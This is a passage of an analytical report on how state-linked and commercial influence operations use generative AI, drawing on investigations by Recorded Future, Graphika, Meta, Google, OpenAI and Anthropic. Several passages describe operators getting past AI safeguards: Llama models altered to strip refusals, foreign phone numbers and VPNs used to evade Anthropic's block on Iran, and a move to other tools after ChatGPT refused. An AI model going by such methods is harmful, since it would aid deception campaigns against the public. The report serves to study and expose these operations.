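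In 2024, CopyCop's leftover text pointed to OpenAI's hosted models. By 2025, Recorded Future judged that CopyCop was very likely running versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The evidence included a chat login page on infrastructure tied to John Mark Dougan and a script visible on his screen in a television interview. Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, very likely runs the sites, and he had complained publicly that existing models had a Western bias. The US Treasury says Russian military intelligence helped pay for his servers.

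After the move, no developer could see CopyCop's prompts. But removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and the sites kept publishing the model's confused replies as news.

CopyCop and Doppelgänger have grown more alike. Accounts tied to Doppelgänger have promoted CopyCop's stories, and both operations track their visitors with tools other than Google's. Recorded Future notes that sanctions make Western analytics services hard for such operators to use, which would push both towards substitutes independently. The promotion is stronger evidence of a connection because it shows that the two campaigns can work towards the same goal. But a common sponsor in Moscow could have arranged that, and it does not show that either campaign got the rewriting method from the other.

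In the Chinese case, 11 sites disguised CGTN's articles. Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* names them after the translator's term "false friends". The operators set up most of the sites in the first three months of 2025 and published in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. One page's code contained the prompt used to generate its logo, a request for a "vibrant and sleek" design. Some thumbnails still showed CGTN's own logo.

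Graphika could not say who ran the sites. Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media* reports that their posting schedule matched CGTN's to the minute, and that France's VIGINUM later linked them to Chinese state media.

Falsos Amigos started after CopyCop had become well known, but Chinese public relations firms had also been using fake news sites since 2022, according to research cited by the Miami Herald. Graphika's *Glass Onion* traced technical links from spoofed domains, one of them imitating the *Los Angeles Times*, to a wide group of Chinese companies. Google had earlier grouped four such firms together, and Graphika found that more were involved. Spamouflage accounts promoted some of the sites.

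Shared suppliers are a well-supported explanation for fake news sites within China. Independent adoption is enough to explain the use of AI to summarise and translate. CopyCop put a political slant on other people's journalism, while Falsos Amigos disguised a single broadcaster's work. Any popular chatbot could do either job.

### Generated images and video

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, impersonates European authorities, journalists and fact-checkers, often with AI-generated voices. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, it promoted a film called *Olympics Has Fallen*, in which a fake Tom Cruise disparages the International Olympic Committee. The campaign's methods resemble Doppelgänger's, but it uses separate accounts and infrastructure.

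Another Russia-aligned campaign, Operation Undercut, spread AI-generated cartoons and altered videos accusing President Maia Sandu of corruption around Moldova's September 2025 election. Overload claimed that a medical condition made her unfit for office, and CopyCop attacked her too. Recorded Future, which exposed Undercut in 2024, treated it as the work of the Social Design Agency, the company linked to Doppelgänger. Undercut and Doppelgänger therefore look like one contractor using similar methods in operations that investigators named separately. Overload's similarity to them is harder to explain. Shared instructions would explain the common target, but no public evidence shows whether Overload's staff learned from the other campaigns.

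Another case points more clearly to a contractor serving several clients. In June 2025, OpenAI exposed Sneer Review, an operation likely from China that used ChatGPT to write posts and the comments beneath them. Graphika then saw accounts on X use the same tactic for and against China, and in support of Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's ruling party. The campaigns repeated weekly, sometimes with identical comments. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that a commercial operator was probably working for all of them, in which case the tactic may never have spread beyond that operator.

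On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran from about 11.17 to 12.18 local time. At 12.05 an account in the PRISONBREAK network posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance. The earliest genuine footage that Fittarelli and colleagues found on X was posted a minute later. International news outlets republished the fake video before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. From 12.36 the network's accounts told people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. One of these appeals got 46,000 views, but the others drew almost no attention.

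The attribution relies heavily on timing. Fittarelli and colleagues tested rival explanations against the evidence. They judged the evidence most consistent with the work of an Israeli agency, or a contractor under its close supervision. They thought a US agency fit the evidence less well and another government was unlikely. They accept that a professional team could conceivably have produced the material without advance notice, and call the attribution inconclusive.

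Four minutes after the explosion video, an account called @TelAviv_Tehran posted its own AI-generated scene of the prison burning. The account openly used an AI-generated woman as its reporter. The investigators could examine 83 of the accounts that had reposted one of its items. Seventy looked like paid amplifiers, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. That overlap alone shows only a shared supplier. The four-minute gap is harder to explain that way, and Fittarelli and colleagues have medium confidence that @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK were coordinating.

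PRISONBREAK also made fake BBC Persian clips. Russian operators fake news broadcasts too, but the idea is so obvious that the similarity doesn't imply anyone behind PRISONBREAK had studied them. The network also used even older tricks, cropping other people's protest videos or laying chanting from one recording over footage from another.

### Who posted synthetic media in the Iran war

Many accounts posted AI-generated footage during the fighting of June 2025 and the longer war that began on 28 February 2026. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) write in *InfoOps Bench* that Iranian state actors flooded social media with it. Official outlets did, but much of the most-viewed material came from accounts that nobody has tied to a state.

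Official accounts posted AI-generated content under their own names. In June 2025 the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, posted "Doomsday in Tel Aviv", a video of a ruined city. EDMO's *The First AI War*, from a European network of disinformation researchers, traces the clip to an Arabic-language TikTok account that regularly makes AI fantasies of destruction. Other Iranian outlets soon published a compilation of almost entirely generated footage. The *Tehran Times* clip is a documented case of a state-affiliated newspaper borrowing from an individual creator, but the newspaper took a finished video, which didn't require learning to make one. Because the newspaper published it openly, this was propaganda with false content rather than an influence operation.

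In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) identified at least 62 covert accounts affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, whose owners claimed to live in places such as Texas, Chile, Scotland and Ireland. The accounts posing as Scottish built a following with landscape photographs and support for independence before they turned to pro-Iranian messages (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026). The profiles that vanished during the 2025 outage had also argued about Scottish independence. Both sets may be the work of one Iranian operator that rebuilt after exposure, in which case the cover story did not spread to a new actor.

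The largest audiences belonged to accounts whose motives are unknown. *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, ISD, 2026) describes two networks on X, with 23 and 18 accounts. Together their posts drew more than a billion views in the war's first month. Both networks bought verification badges, posed largely as news outlets and mostly reposted their own members. One account had changed its name 69 times. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared posts from the larger network, but ISD found no further sign of state backing and could not tell whether the owners wanted money or believed in the cause.

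Others plainly wanted money. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described a man in Pakistan who managed 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos. The accounts had taken names like "Iran War Monitor" on 27 February, a day before the war. The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* reported that other accounts run from Pakistan posed as "IDF Girl", for the opposite side. NDTV's *Pakistan Man Hacked 31 Accounts To Spread AI Videos Amid US-Israel-Iran Conflict* reported Bier's claim that in 99 per cent of cases the people posting such videos were after X's payments to popular accounts. He offered no data for the figure, though X, unlike outsiders, can see the payments.

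These groups had access to the same video generators, and X paid accounts for attention regardless of their politics. Independent adoption therefore accounts for most of the resemblance. The accounts surely imitated each other too, since they could see which of their rivals' clips were popular, but imitation would have left the same public record as independent adoption.

### Speed, scale and reach

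In their November 2025 review of nine operations, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but quality stayed low and few real users engaged. They thought researchers had largely overstated how sophisticated such operations would become. The cases support their finding on quality. In Falsos Amigos and CopyCop, operators used AI to produce more articles and sites but didn't check them for leftover AI text.

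The finding about reach is less secure because all nine operations had already been caught, and poorly executed ones are easier to catch. A few teams also make many of the discoveries. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub was first to spot CopyCop, PRISONBREAK and the Revolutionary Guard accounts, so what outsiders know depends partly on where that group looks.

Even allowing for artificial inflation, the billion views in 2026 are an exception on a scale not anticipated in the review. ISD attributed them to X's recommendation feed and to reposts by large accounts. One AI-generated video of missiles striking Tel Aviv drew 11 million views. But the larger network's most popular post, with more than 16 million views, was a list of countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, so reaching a huge audience did not require synthetic media.

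In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, based on how people use the technology. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Many interviewees had expected a wave of deceptive videos of candidates but saw few. The researchers sorted the portrayals they did find by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was favorable.

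| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as two opposition leaders' faces in a comic Bollywood scene | "Deepfakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious on purpose, to avoid defamation charges and protect the reputation of accounts they had spent years building. One consultant made a candidate's picture deliberately cartoonish and thought it delivered its message just as well. Most of this content falls outside influence operations in the narrow sense, since nobody hid who was speaking. Graphika's investigators treat visible signs of AI as a flaw, which is fair for a sham newspaper but not for a campaign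 cartoon, which may not be meant to deceive anyone.

Investigators found hidden uses of AI elsewhere. An Indian influencer said that people paid to make a hashtag trend now took their captions from ChatGPT, because fact-checkers notice when everyone posts the same words. Human workers still did the posting because their labour was cheap. In Taiwan, investigators had long caught mainland Chinese operators by their errors in converting simplified characters to traditional ones, which AI helps them avoid. If AI makes some operators harder to find, a review of the operations that investigators have found will understate how well AI works.

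The interviews also include a first-hand account of how a technique came into use, which is rare in this field. A consultant from northern India could work in regions whose languages he didn't speak because his local staff were already translating their messages to him with ChatGPT on their phones, which they had picked up as ordinary users. Daepp and colleagues have no equivalent account from Taiwan, where they interviewed people who track influence operations but none who run them.

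## What social media companies' takedown reports show

Outside investigators had to work out who ran CopyCop and PRISONBREAK from posting times, server records and the operators' mistakes. A social media company needs to infer less because it has records of logins and advertising payments on its own service. Since 2017, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published reports on the networks it removes. These reports show how the use of one AI technique, the computer-generated profile picture, grew from an early case until most of the networks it removed were using it.

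### How a platform finds and removes a network

Automated systems remove most fake accounts. A Meta representative told Canadian parliamentarians, according to the transcript at openparliament.ca, that the company had disabled more than two billion that year, over 99% of them before any user complained. Specialist investigators look for the influence operations that these systems miss. They start with a lead, such as a group of accounts that behave alike or a tip from another company, and trace what the accounts share until they can outline the network. Meta then removes the whole network at once, which makes it harder for the operators to return. Its rules forbid "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people, regardless of what they post.

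Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes one of these investigations. Operators in Iran ran 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Pages, aimed mainly at Americans. A few "creator" accounts had detailed backstories and several AI-generated portraits each. Their personas included an American political scientist with a doctorate and an Albanian cartoonist. A larger ring of simpler accounts liked and commented on the creators' posts. After the takedown, the operators quickly returned with new accounts that had almost no persona and did little except comment. An outsider might have attributed the new accounts to a different, less skilled operator, but Meta could connect them to the people it had just removed.

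Advertising also leaves records. The operators of a network from China, who presented its Pages as the work of Taiwanese volunteers, spent about $15,000 on ads and paid mostly in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and New Taiwan dollars. Meta thought they probably chose these currencies to look more legitimate, though paying in yuan seems unlikely to have made them look Taiwanese.

Takedown reports can sometimes show how two operators came to share a technique. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Doppelgänger and a more recent Russian network outsourced work to the same contractor. ANO Dialog, which Moscow's city government founded in 2019, ran the more recent network. The shared contractor could readily explain why both campaigns sent readers through chains of redirecting links. In another Russian network, Meta found people it had earlier suspected of ties to the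 Internet Research Agency, which closed in 2023.

A client can also spread a technique by instructing the people it hires. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes freelance social media managers in Mali, Nigeria, Angola and several other African countries who ran Pages posing as local news outlets. They often published identical or nearly identical ads within two days of one another, with the same disguised spellings, such as "fr@nce" and "4ng0la". Meta concluded that they worked independently but probably received central instructions from Russia through channels outside its platforms. In most cases it had no evidence that they knew who was behind the work. Counting operators by their accounts would therefore show dozens of people using the same technique, even if none had copied another.

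### What the reports leave out

Meta usually says that its investigation "found links to individuals in Russia" or Iran without saying what the links were. It has good reason to withhold these details, since they would show operators what to hide, but without them nobody outside the company can check the attribution. Meta also sees only the activity on its own services, so it saw the African freelancers' ads but not the messages that told them what to post.

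The reports also describe techniques incompletely. In August 2026 Meta wrote that every network in its report had used some generative AI that it could identify. Yet its summaries of two of the nine shorter cases don't mention AI, so a reader can't tell whether those operators made one profile picture or hundreds of articles. The reports seldom name the AI product, which would be the most useful fact for deciding whether two operators had simply bought the same one.

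Removed posts mostly disappear from public view. Meta keeps an archive of them for researchers it has vetted. Everyone else must rely on Meta's description and a few screenshots, unless somebody saved the posts beforehand.

### Generated faces

An operator who uses a stolen photograph for a fake account risks exposure, because anyone can find the original with a reverse image search. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, removes that risk by producing new faces, so a search finds no earlier copy. It consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One produces pictures and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and both improve until the first can make convincing faces of people who don't exist.

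The method for generating fake faces dates from 2014, according to OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022), but it took some years to become good. The website This Person Does Not Exist opened in February 2019 and gave every visitor a new generated face for free.

In December 2019, Facebook removed a network of 610 accounts, 89 Pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts that promoted The BL ("The Beauty of Life"), a pro-Trump media outlet. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, Gleicher (2019) linked the network to Epoch Media Group, an American media organisation, and to people in Vietnam working on its behalf. Some of the accounts had AI-generated portraits, posed as Americans and shared The BL's material in groups.

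Facebook's records included information that outsiders could not have known. Genuine and fake accounts in the network had spent nearly $9.5 million on ads, in seven currencies. About 55 million accounts followed the network's Pages, and the vast majority of these followers were outside the United States, although the network targeted mostly Americans.

The fact-checking site Snopes noticed the network before Facebook did. It had been following The BL since October, and a week before the takedown it published *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive ‘BL’ Network, It’s Not Working* (2019), which described the fake profiles running The BL's groups. On the day of the takedown, Nimmo, Eib and colleagues published *#OperationFFS* (2019), an analysis that named the case after its "fake face swarm". The New York Times' *Facebook Discovers Fakes That Mark New Step for Disinformation* (2019) presented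 the faces as new to researchers.

Operators with closer ties to governments soon used such faces too. PeaceData, the Internet Research Agency's sham news site, used them in 2020. Meta's *December 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) lists an Iranian network of 134 accounts that posed as people in Scotland and England, some with probable GAN faces. A Meta statement reproduced on the website Hack Liberty describes a network from Belarus whose invented journalists and activists criticised Poland's treatment of migrants at the border. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) reports that a network linked to the Cuban government used AI-generated profile pictures to influence politics at home.

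By then the technique was common. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, stated that more than two-thirds of the networks Meta had disrupted between January and November 2022 included accounts that probably had GAN-generated faces. The figure counts networks rather than accounts, so it includes any network with even a handful of generated faces among hundreds of stolen ones.

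### Copying, or a free website?

A media group used AI-generated faces before most of the known state-linked networks did, so states could have copied it. The BL takedown was widely reported, and PeaceData appeared the following year.

But the website This Person Does Not Exist is enough to explain the spread. The Record's *After more than 200 takedowns* (2022) names it as an easy source of generated faces, and it had been open for ten months when Facebook acted against The BL. Every operator using a stolen photograph had the same reason to replace it. Marketers on LinkedIn also used generated faces to deceive people, according to an NPR investigation cited by OPB, and like the Cambodian scammers, they had little reason to study political propaganda.

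The speed of adoption doesn't show whether operators copied one another or found the tool independently. If a fixed share of the remaining non-users discovers a free tool each year, adoption is fastest at the start and slows as fewer non-users remain. If operators copy one another, adoption starts slowly and speeds up as there are more users to copy. Nimmo and Agranovich describe a rapid rise since 2019, but their figures give the dates of takedowns, not of the first use of an AI-generated face. The tool was also becoming better known, which would have sped up independent adoption too.

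A third possibility is that some operators didn't choose the faces. They may have bought fake accounts that already had generated portraits, acquiring the technique with the accounts. Meta's published figures don't separate bought accounts from accounts that operators created themselves. Finding the same rare portrait in two networks would point to a common seller or a common operator, but checking for this requires the removed accounts.

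Operators adopted AI-generated faces without much proof that they worked. Nimmo and Agranovich thought operators might be trying to evade outside investigators who rely on image searches. The faces gave no protection against Meta, whose investigators looked at behaviour. Some operators still do without them. The Pakistani military's public relations wing, whose network Meta removed before its March 2026 report, used AI to research targets, write posts in English and Urdu and make video interviews with invented journalists, but it used stolen pictures of people in Balochi dress for some of its personas.

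### From the 2024 elections to 2026

At the end of 2024, a year of many national elections, Meta judged that AI had mattered little. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the company had stopped about 20 covert influence operations that year, most of them from Russia. Tech.co's *Russia Behind Removed Covert Influence Campaigns, Says Meta* described AI's role as surprisingly small.

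A year later Meta wrote that many of the networks it disrupted were at least testing AI. An Indian network, for instance, used it for portraits, biographies, images, captions and comments. By August 2026 Meta was calling AI-made content a "near-standard component" of influence operations. Its judgement changed less than this suggests, because in 2024 it was assessing how much AI mattered, while the 2026 statement is about how many networks used it. In August 2026 Meta also repeated its claim from the year before that its detection methods worked against operations that used AI.

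The August report describes more elaborate uses. The International Burke Institute, the sham think tank whose promoters used ChatGPT, had fictitious analysts with AI-generated portraits and matching videos of them speaking to the camera. Its Facebook Pages had about 200 followers. An Israeli operation, probably working for several clients, connected its fake accounts directly to an AI service that wrote comments to suit each post. Its operators called the arrangement "Mother-Child", after the main accounts and the automated ones that promoted them. About 248,000 accounts, possibly including the operation's own fakes, followed at least one of its Instagram accounts.

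Meta also found AI-generated video in networks from Russia and Iran and in operations for hire, and took this as a sign that "the capability is diffusing". More kinds of operator do now have it, but each could have bought commercial video tools independently, as Synthesia's customers probably did.

There is some reason to doubt Meta's confidence in its own defences. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, bought fake engagement to see which platforms would stop it. On Instagram, sellers delivered more than three times the expected number of fake comments on ads within 72 hours. They delivered about a quarter of the expected number on X, about a fifth on YouTube and none on TikTok. Buying comments is only a small part of an influence operation, but it is the part for which the Israeli network used AI.

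Other companies publish less about methods. TikTok describes individual networks, and most of those it reported in early 2024 came from the same country as their audience, according to The Boston Globe (2024). South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down covert influence networks targeting Philippines midterm elections* reported the same of three networks TikTok removed before the May 2025 vote. NATO StratCom COE found that, of the platforms it tested, which included X, only TikTok published detailed information about covert operations during the study period. Before its change of name and owner, when it was still Twitter, X had released archives of posts from state-linked networks for anyone to download.

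Google publishes the most entries but gives the least detail in each. A typical line in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) gives the number of YouTube channels removed, the language, usually a country of origin, and whom the campaign praised or attacked. None of the lines mentions AI, so the bulletins are useless for tracking AI techniques, but they clearly show how hard it is to count operations.

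### Why the number of cases is hard to interpret

The number of removals Google listed nearly doubled in the spring of 2026. The table combines the first-quarter bulletin with April and May from Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026).

| Month of 2026 | Removals listed | With a country of origin | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| February | 29 | 27 | 2 |
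| March | 32 | 31 | 1 |
| April | 34 | 21 | 13 |
| May | 60 | 29 | 31 |

All of the growth between March and May came from entries without a country of origin, while the number of entries with one fell slightly. Google gives no reason in the bulletins. There may have been a burst of new campaigns that Google could not trace to a country, many of them about Korean or Indonesian politics. Google may also have found a better way to detect such campaigns, or begun listing cases it would previously have left out.

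Some entries cover the same operation. A Chinese network and a Russian consulting firm both appear every month, with 1,096 of the Chinese network's channels removed in March and 5,090 in May. Several entries began with a lead from Meta, so combining the two companies' lists could count one operation twice.

The number of published cases is the product of how many operations use a technique, what share of them investigators find, and what share of those the company discloses. With invented figures, it is easy to see how little a doubling proves:

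| | Operations using the technique | Share found | Share disclosed | Published cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| More spread | 200 | 20% | 50% | 20 |
| More searching | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| More disclosure | 100 | 20% | 100% | 20 |
| Less spread, much more searching | 50 | 80% | 50% | 20 |

In the last row the technique has become half as common and the published cases have still doubled.

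Companies' disclosure practices have changed over time. The Irish Times' *TikTok discovers 'covert influence operation' targeting Ireland* (2023) reports that TikTok removed a network of 72 accounts aimed at Ireland in 2023, and that the public learned of it because a new European code required platforms to report such operations. Meta published monthly reports through most of 2020 and 2021, moved to quarterly reports in 2022, and went to two a year in December 2025. At that point it also revised its rules on inauthentic behaviour and warned that the report was not meant to reflect all its enforcement.

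How much companies search for influence operations also changes. Twitter dismissed about half its staff in November 2022, while Meta's investigators now use language models to sort through networks of up to hundreds of thousands of accounts. Outside researchers' coverage is incomplete too. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, a paper by Chenning Sun, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues, notes that most methods for detecting coordination suit text and that video platforms remain largely unexplored.

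Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) reports 52 networks for 2021, while Clegg's figure for 2024 is about 20. ChatGPT and its competitors made persona networks much cheaper to run between those years. The lower total does not establish that AI reduced the number of influence operations, because the totals also depend on how Meta counts cases. For example, Meta treats some returning networks as repeat offenders and removes them under a separate procedure, so a persistent operator may add little to the count of new cases.

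A percentage, such as Meta's two-thirds for generated faces, is safer than a count because it stays the same if investigators find twice as many operations of every kind. It becomes misleading when they get better at finding only the operations that use AI, or only those that don't. Suppose that 50 of 100 operations use AI and investigators find 20% of each group. They find 10 AI users and 10 non-users, so the share is 50%. If AI companies then start passing on leads and investigators find 60% of the AI users, they find 30 AI users and 10 non-users. The share rises to 75% even though no operator has changed its methods.

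AI companies now pass on such leads. Information from OpenAI led Meta to the Burke Institute network, and Meta alerted OpenAI to No Bell. A network found because its operators used ChatGPT will always count as one that uses AI. But Meta found most of its August cases by other means, so this can't explain the whole rise from two-thirds of networks using generated faces in 2022 to every reported network using some AI in 2026. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 figure includes text, video and any other use of AI that Meta could recognise.

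## What AI companies' reports show about state-linked operators

Meta's investigators usually find a network after its accounts have been posting for a while. Developers of hosted models can see operators earlier, as they draft posts, plan campaigns and write reports for their superiors. OpenAI has published such cases since early 2024, and Anthropic since 2025. Their reports give the public its closest view of operators at work, but much of the information in them is what the operators said about themselves.

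### Where a developer's view begins and ends

Anthropic can no longer see an operation once it goes live, so it then depends on public posts, other companies' data and press reports. OpenAI's investigators often find where ChatGPT's output was posted by searching social media for its exact wording. This works only if the operator posted the text publicly and left it mostly unchanged.

Operators sometimes tell a model who they are, which gives AI companies direct evidence that outside investigators rarely get. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Iranian propagandists in its September 2026 report used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. They repeatedly told Claude the names of their institutions and what their jobs were. Anthropic also found the institutions' branding in document footers and confirmed several people's roles from public sources.

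A developer sees only the work that operators choose to give its model, which may not include the propaganda. Operators in the Russian operation Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

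Anthropic published the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they aren't a representative sample and can't be used to estimate what share of operators use AI in any particular way.

### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. Under the six-part plan, operators would spread negative comments about her, send politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, direct public anger at American tariffs, and post cheerful material about Inner Mongolia.

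ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The status report covered five of the six topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and included a claim that the team had asked Japanese influencers for support.

It also named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which was rare enough for investigators to search for. OpenAI found small numbers of posts using it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, from late October. The posts carried memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the harm tariffs were doing to Japanese farmers. In November, other accounts posted the same memes with a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. One YouTube channel had used both versions under the same video, which suggested that the original operators had corrected their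 own Japanese, rather than that imitators had copied the memes.

Few people saw the campaign. No version of the YouTube video had more than four views by late November, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. The investigators probably missed some of the campaign, since the user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably used another image generator. This looks like displacement, but the refusal may not have caused it. The user's reports describe teams that already ran models on their own machines and may have planned to make the images that way all along.

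The reports made many other claims, and OpenAI checked those that could have left public traces.

| Claim in the user's reports | What OpenAI found |
| --- | --- |
| Operators faked the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone | Voice of America had reported such posts in 2023, and an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" had posted an obituary that August |
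| Operators provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints until X restricted his account | X had restricted the account by November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm the complaints |
| Operators opened Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names, in case the dissidents moved there | Five imitations of Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No independent evidence |
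| The user's province had 300 operators, and other provinces had equivalent teams | No independent evidence |
| Teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 | No confirmation, though OpenAI had caught other users from China planning to use open-weight models |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 are Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8 identifies objects in images. The claims about what operators posted are fairly reliable. The claims about staffing and software could be true, but their source has a reason to make the programme look large and modern.

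The user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, drew over 300 shares or comments. This figure is more believable because it is unflattering to the unit. Harassment may still have worked in ways that shares and comments don't measure. The reports describe dissidents who posted less or gave up altogether, and OpenAI thought such claims should be taken seriously because the campaigns combined online abuse with physical intimidation.

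The reports also connect the programme to Spamouflage. The user called a website that published dissidents' personal details a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", the exact phrase in the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied to Spamouflage in 2024. Meta had already attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The reports mention more than 100 tactics, sorted by theme. OpenAI does not say how this list circulated. If teams in other provinces work from it, Chinese police units may be getting their techniques through official instructions, which would be enough to explain why their campaigns resemble each other.

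### Two smaller Chinese networks

The Chinese operation Nine-emdash Line posted mostly on X. OpenAI reported that the operators also asked ChatGPT to identify niche blogs and lightly regulated forums in Europe, America and Southeast Asia. They may have been looking for places where moderators would be less likely to notice their posts.

The Tech and Tariffs network, which OpenAI exposed in June 2026, produced short comments and cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate technology. The users told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. In language typical of China's public security system, they also asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and incidents involving the police. One user called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for. It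 put the operation in Category One of the Breakout Scale.

A related group of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those posts appeared to have been generated with OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked the two groups because the accounts reposted one another and once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. The link is plausible, but OpenAI was investigating an attack on its own reputation, and outsiders would need the full list of accounts to check its conclusion.

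OpenAI compared this to a 2022 campaign in which Spamouflage accounts attacked the Australian mining company Lynas over a planned rare-earths plant in Texas. In both cases, fake accounts targeted a foreign company in an industry that Beijing had made a priority. One Chinese operator may have learned the method from another. But Spamouflage also has links to Chinese police, so two units of the same system may simply have been serving the same policy.

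### Invented experts and think tanks

The Russian operation No Bell depended on an author who doesn't seem to exist. Dr Manuel Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen and worked for an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found no record of him in Norwegian research databases, and his photograph had appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Godsin's name was on 53 online articles, many of them on African news sites.

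The ChatGPT user behind No Bell sometimes pasted in a manager's Russian-language corrections. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said would antagonise Trump's team. The user also had ChatGPT write image prompts for Gemini, Google's model, and alter a picture that Gemini had apparently produced. That picture became the banner of a Facebook Page about Kenya. OpenAI and Google could each have seen only part of the work.

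The International Burke Institute used the names of real people on its website, which was registered in February 2025 and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the site also included at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

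The institute published the copied scholarship alongside its own "sovereignty index," which made Russia look good. Reports based on the index attacked Western governments, and one compared France under President Macron to a safe opened to sell off its contents. ChatGPT wrote posts promoting this material but did not write the reports. Telegram channels linked to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's own accounts had. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but could not tell how they were connected to the Russian operators.

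Dark Clark went further and ran an organisation with real employees. Its Social Research Center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The centre's leader, Mia Clark, was invented. The local staff apparently did their research in good faith and wrote most of what the centre published. OpenAI thought the operators controlled the centre because they discussed pay scales, hiring and firing in their ChatGPT-written reports, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

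The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another clip, during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim. Lautman adds that operators impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events for use in propaganda against Ukraine.

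OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, its first case at that level. The operators had told their superiors that news outlets picked up their stories, but fact-checkers and governments also responded in public, so the rating doesn't depend only on the operators' word. A denial is good evidence that officials thought a rumour was spreading, but much weaker evidence of how many people believed it. Publicising the denial may also have brought the rumour to people who would otherwise have missed it.

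Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed on the same day in October 2026, used seven fake journalists to offer articles to existing publications and had no institution of its own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes the seven as Western personas. According to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", wrote in a small Florida newspaper to warn Americans about the war with Iran, and his byline also appeared on Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor.

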